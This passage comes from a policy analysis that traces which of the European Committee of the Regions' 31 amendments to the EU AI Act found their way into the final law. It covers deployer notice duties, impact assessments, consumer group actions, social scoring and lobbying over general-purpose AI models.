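By its opinion of 7 May 2026, the Committee was also worried about the burden of the rules. In its press release *Regions and cities call for clearer EU digital rules*, the Committee acknowledged the benefits of sandboxes but warned that overly complex requirements could defeat their purpose. It also complained that nobody had properly assessed the impact of the current proposals. The Commission had not prepared an impact assessment for the Digital Omnibus on AI, arguing that the changes were technical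 and offered no real policy options to compare.

The rapporteur, Pehr Granfalk, a municipal councillor from Solna in Sweden, called for "accessible AI sandboxes" among other kinds of support for local and regional authorities. The law adopted two months later requires any sandbox that the AI Office opens to give priority access to start-ups, small and medium-sized companies, and companies that have just outgrown that category. It does not give municipalities the same priority.

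## The closest matches and who else asked for them

The Act comes closest to the opinion on matters that concern everyone, not only local government. The Committee wanted people to know when a high-risk system is used on them, and deployers to assess the system's effects before using it. It also wanted digital infrastructure and elections on the list of high-risk uses, and consumer organisations to be able to sue on behalf of groups of people. The Act meets all five requests at least in part. Others had also made most of these requests, and the Committee appears to have taken one almost word for word from a German consumer federation.

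### Notice to the people affected

The proposal would have let a company use a high-risk system to help reject a job applicant without telling her about it. In amendments 6 and 19, the European Committee of the Regions asked for the people concerned to receive clear information and to be able to look up such uses publicly. It did not specify who had to inform them. It added the duty to an article about how providers design their systems, although a provider rarely knows whom its customers will assess.

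Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when a system from Annex III, the Act's main list of high-risk uses, makes or helps make decisions about them. A town that uses software to assess applications for social assistance must therefore tell the applicants. A hospital has no such duty for the AI in a medical device, which is high-risk under a different part of the Act. Public authorities must also register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database. Private deployers don't have to, so the public can look up only some of the uses.

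In August 2021, vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, made an overlapping demand. Its *Artificial intelligence needs real world regulation* (2021) asked for consumers to receive an explanation of their own result on request. In October, *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), from vzbv's European federation, BEUC, added that consumers should always know that automation is taking place. On 30 November, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), from 114 civil society organisations, called for people affected by any high-risk system to be notified, including of their right to request an explanation.

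The general approach contained no general duty of this kind. The European Parliament added one in its amendments of June 2023, in nearly the same words as Article 26(11). Its version also required deployers to mention the right to an explanation, as the civil society statement had proposed but the Committee had not. Parliament's text is therefore closer to the statement than to the Committee's opinion.

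### An assessment before use

The ethical assessment in amendment 24 would have required every user of a high-risk system to name the values behind its decision, explain how it had weighed them and keep checking the system's actual impact throughout its life.

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment instead. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, but it does not have to explain its values. It must update the assessment when these facts change and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

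The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover systems for critical infrastructure. The Committee thus obtained a duty that applies to its own members but not to most private employers. If a city and a supermarket chain buy the same recruitment software, only the city must assess its effects on people's rights.

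The Commission's expert group on AI had recommended fundamental rights impact assessments before the Committee's opinion, in its voluntary ethics guidelines of April 2019. The 114 civil society organisations wanted to make them compulsory for all deployers, but published their statement too late for the Committee to have based its amendment on it. The Committee therefore probably reached its version separately.

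Parliament was discussing the assessment by June 2022, when its committees were considering some 3,000 amendments to the proposal. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reports that the social democrats and several other groups supported the assessment. Brando Benifei, a social democrat and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called it a crucial point missing from the proposal. Rink belongs to the same political family and could have raised the matter with him, but no known document shows that this happened. Parliament also used the campaigners' term rather than the Committee's.

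Parliament's position of June 2023 would have required companies as well as public institutions to carry out the assessment. ECNL's *Big win for fundamental rights* (2023) welcomed this. ECNL, a legal centre for non-profit organisations, had signed the 2021 statement. The governments' general approach had no such duty, so the limited group in Article 27 looks like a compromise between them and Parliament.

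Neither this assessment nor the notice under Article 26(11) is compulsory yet. The EU's 2026 amending regulation postponed both until 2 December 2027.

### Infrastructure, elections and group actions

Both amendment 31 and the Act cover AI in digital infrastructure only when it is a safety component. The Council was already adding digital infrastructure to the high-risk list when the Committee voted. The Act's entry applies to critical digital infrastructure, which includes telecommunications networks and data centres. In 2026 the legislators narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so software that only improves a network's performance normally falls outside it.

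The Committee hardly asked for rules on elections. In recommendation 10 it only "wonders why" AI systems used in democratic processes are not on the list, and it did not add them when it rewrote the list in amendment 31. The Act now covers systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. That does not include vote-counting software, which the Committee's phrase could have covered.

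Parliament added the entry in June 2023 and did not need the Committee to suggest it. Its October 2020 resolution on the ethics of AI, which the legislators cite in recital 8, had already listed electoral processes and political campaigns among high-risk uses.

The request for group actions has the clearest origin. A 2020 EU directive allows approved organisations to sue companies on behalf of many consumers, for compensation or to stop an illegal practice, but only under the laws listed in its first annex. vzbv asked the legislators to add the AI Act to that annex "to ensure that consumer organisations can enforce" it. The Committee made the same request in recommendation 22, in almost the same sentence, and put the directive's number in double brackets, as vzbv had. Recommendation 7 also shares the distinctive phrase "AI-driven decisions of systems employed by professional users" with vzbv's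 paper.

vzbv published its paper on 5 August 2021, eight weeks before the Committee's own commission approved the draft opinion. Unless both borrowed from an unknown third text, somebody involved in the opinion used vzbv's paper. The Committee was therefore passing on a lobby group's demand, and others were doing the same. BEUC asked for the identical change in October and pointed out that the Commission had included such a provision in its proposal for the Digital Services Act.

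Parliament's amendments included the change, the Council's general approach did not, and Article 110 of the final Act makes it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the directive also appears in the Act's full title. Article 110 is the closest match to any of the Committee's specific requests. However, it will be of little use to people whose town wrongly refuses them social assistance, because the directive covers businesses' dealings with consumers.

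### Social scoring

Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits and then treating some of them worse. The proposal banned public authorities from doing this if the score led to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that was unjustified or disproportionate. The Committee thought these conditions would be extremely hard to prove. In amendment 17 it proposed banning scoring for general purposes without either condition.

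The Committee's draft was weaker than the Commission's in one respect. For scoring with a specific purpose, it banned unjustified treatment only where there was no human oversight, so an authority could have avoided the ban by appointing an overseer.

Article 5(1)(c) of the Act keeps both conditions that the Committee distrusted. The ban on social scoring also covers private companies, which the Committee had not requested. BEUC, vzbv and the 114 organisations had asked for that, and the Slovenian Presidency's draft of 29 November 2021 already included it. The Act covers the scoring of groups as well as individuals, as the Committee had asked, but Parliament's amendments also covered groups.

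### What the legislators refused

The Committee wanted people to be told that they are dealing with an AI system even when this is obvious (amendments 11 and 25). Article 50 keeps the exception for obvious cases and ties it to what a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would notice. The Committee's rule would have been easier to apply because nobody would have had to argue about what is obvious, but it would have produced many pointless notices.

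Amendment 16 would have defined an AI system as software "combined with social practices, identity and culture". A company could hardly use this definition to work out whether the law applied to its product, though it is a reasonable way to study AI. DOT Europe (2021), the trade association of large internet companies, had asked that September for clearer and more focused definitions, while vzbv wanted to keep the Commission's broad one. The final definition centres on a system's ability to infer from its input how to produce an output, and does not mention culture.

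The most revealing rejected amendment concerns software for public benefits. The proposal classed systems that "evaluate" people's eligibility as high-risk. Amendment 31 would have changed "evaluate" to "evaluate and decide on", because the Committee believed that a "mere analytical and theoretical assessment" of a claim carried no high risk. If a town's software scored each applicant and an official made the decision, the system would probably not have been high-risk under the Committee's wording. The town would have had much less paperwork, but applicants would have lost the notice and the prior assessment that the Committee demanded elsewhere in the same opinion.

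Cost was probably one motive, since the Committee cited an estimate that certifying a system could cost €16,800 to €23,000 on average. Its argument about risk was weak, though, and the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands, the rapporteur's own country, is evidence against it. The Dutch tax authority used software to select applications for officials to check, and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

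The Act keeps "evaluate", but Article 6(3) provides a different exemption. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and only performs, for example, a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for an assessment. The town could use this exemption for software that sorts incoming forms, but not for the scoring software, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. The exemption also has a different origin. The governments had proposed one for "purely accessory" outputs in the general approach, and Parliament had its own test of significant risk. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must still document its reasons and register the system, although the 2026 amendment shortened the registration form.

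### All 31 amendments

The table sorts the amendments by practical effect, not wording. An amendment counts as "already in the proposal" if the Commission's text had the same main effect, and as "partly met" if the Act includes only some of what the Committee wanted to add, or applies it to fewer people or systems.

| Result | Amendments |
|---|---|
| Met in substance (3) | 1 (fundamental rights as a purpose), 26 (invitations to the AI Board), 29 (codes of conduct) |
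| Partly met (11) | 3 (limits on live identification), 6 and 19 (notice), 7 and 22 (discrimination and ethics), 8 (transparency), 12 (make-up of the AI Board), 17 (banned practices), 24 (assessment before use), 30 (list of AI techniques), 31 (high-risk list) |
| Already in the proposal (6) | 5 (migration systems as high-risk), 13 and 28 (local supervision), 14 (access to documents), 15 (confidentiality), 23 (publishing the declaration of conformity) |
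| Not met (11) | 2 and 16 (definition of AI), 4 and 18 (notifying and consulting local authorities), 9 (oversight by public authorities), 10 (national security rules), 11 and 25 (notice when AI is obvious), 20 (other forms of bias), 21 (human involvement in benefit and credit decisions), 27 (sharing expertise) |

Several of these decisions are debatable. Amendments 13 and 28 would count as met if the proposal left local supervision in doubt. Amendment 26 would no longer count as met if "national authorities" in the proposal already included local ones. Amendment 23 also asked for a published summary of each conformity assessment, which the Act does not require. Amendment 30 asked for an open-ended list of AI techniques, and the legislators deleted the list.

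Recital 149 is perhaps the closest match to the Committee's own wording. In amendment 12, the Committee asked for the AI Board's members to "reflect the interests of European society", and under the recital the Board should reflect "the various interests of the AI eco-system". The governments introduced that sentence in the general approach, a year after the opinion. They may have adapted it from the Committee, but the phrase is common and their version refers to the AI sector instead of society.

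### General-purpose models and the stronger lobbies

The opinion never mentions general-purpose AI models, although the rules on them caused the hardest fight of the negotiations. BEUC had already warned in October 2021 that general-purpose systems could become dangerous after release and still fall outside the law, and the Presidency's draft of 29 November had an article on them. But they became a political priority only when OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later.

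The Council's general approach would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. Parliament preferred separate duties for the models themselves. In November 2023, near the end of the trilogue, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for models.

| Who | What they sought | What the Act contains |
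|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Binding duties for all providers of such models, including reducing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material | Documentation and a summary of training content for most models; duties to reduce risks only for the most powerful |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Codes of conduct for models, with no penalties at first | Binding duties and fines, but providers can follow a code of practice to show compliance |
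| OpenAI, 2022 | No automatic high-risk status for general-purpose systems | Separate rules for models, with no automatic high-risk status |

OpenAI's position is known from a 2022 paper it gave EU officials, which Time magazine obtained through freedom of information requests and published in June 2023. The paper is better evidence than any available for the Committee's requests, because it shows a company making a specific demand to the people drafting the text. It does not prove that OpenAI caused the result, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction and many governments were reluctant to burden the technology.

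The French and German governments also had their own companies to protect. Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg both argued that strict rules would hold back European developers. The companies' influence is hard to separate from the governments' own industrial policy, because the companies and governments wanted the same outcome.

Companies had better access than their critics. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. The count covers only disclosed meetings, and it cannot show what anyone said or which clauses changed as a result.

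Unlike the companies and the Committee, the three governments had votes in the Council. Four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law there. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the population, so they needed only one more state. Parliament had to take their late objections seriously, but the three governments did not get the purely voluntary system they wanted.

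Consumer groups had no votes either, but they responded as the negotiations progressed. BEUC published recommendations for the trilogue in July 2023 and mostly favoured Parliament's text, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament’s approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*. In October it criticised the emerging rules on generative AI as unclear and complex, as Agence Europe's *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations* reports. By then the Committee's opinion was almost two years old and contained nothing on general-purpose models that a negotiator could have used.
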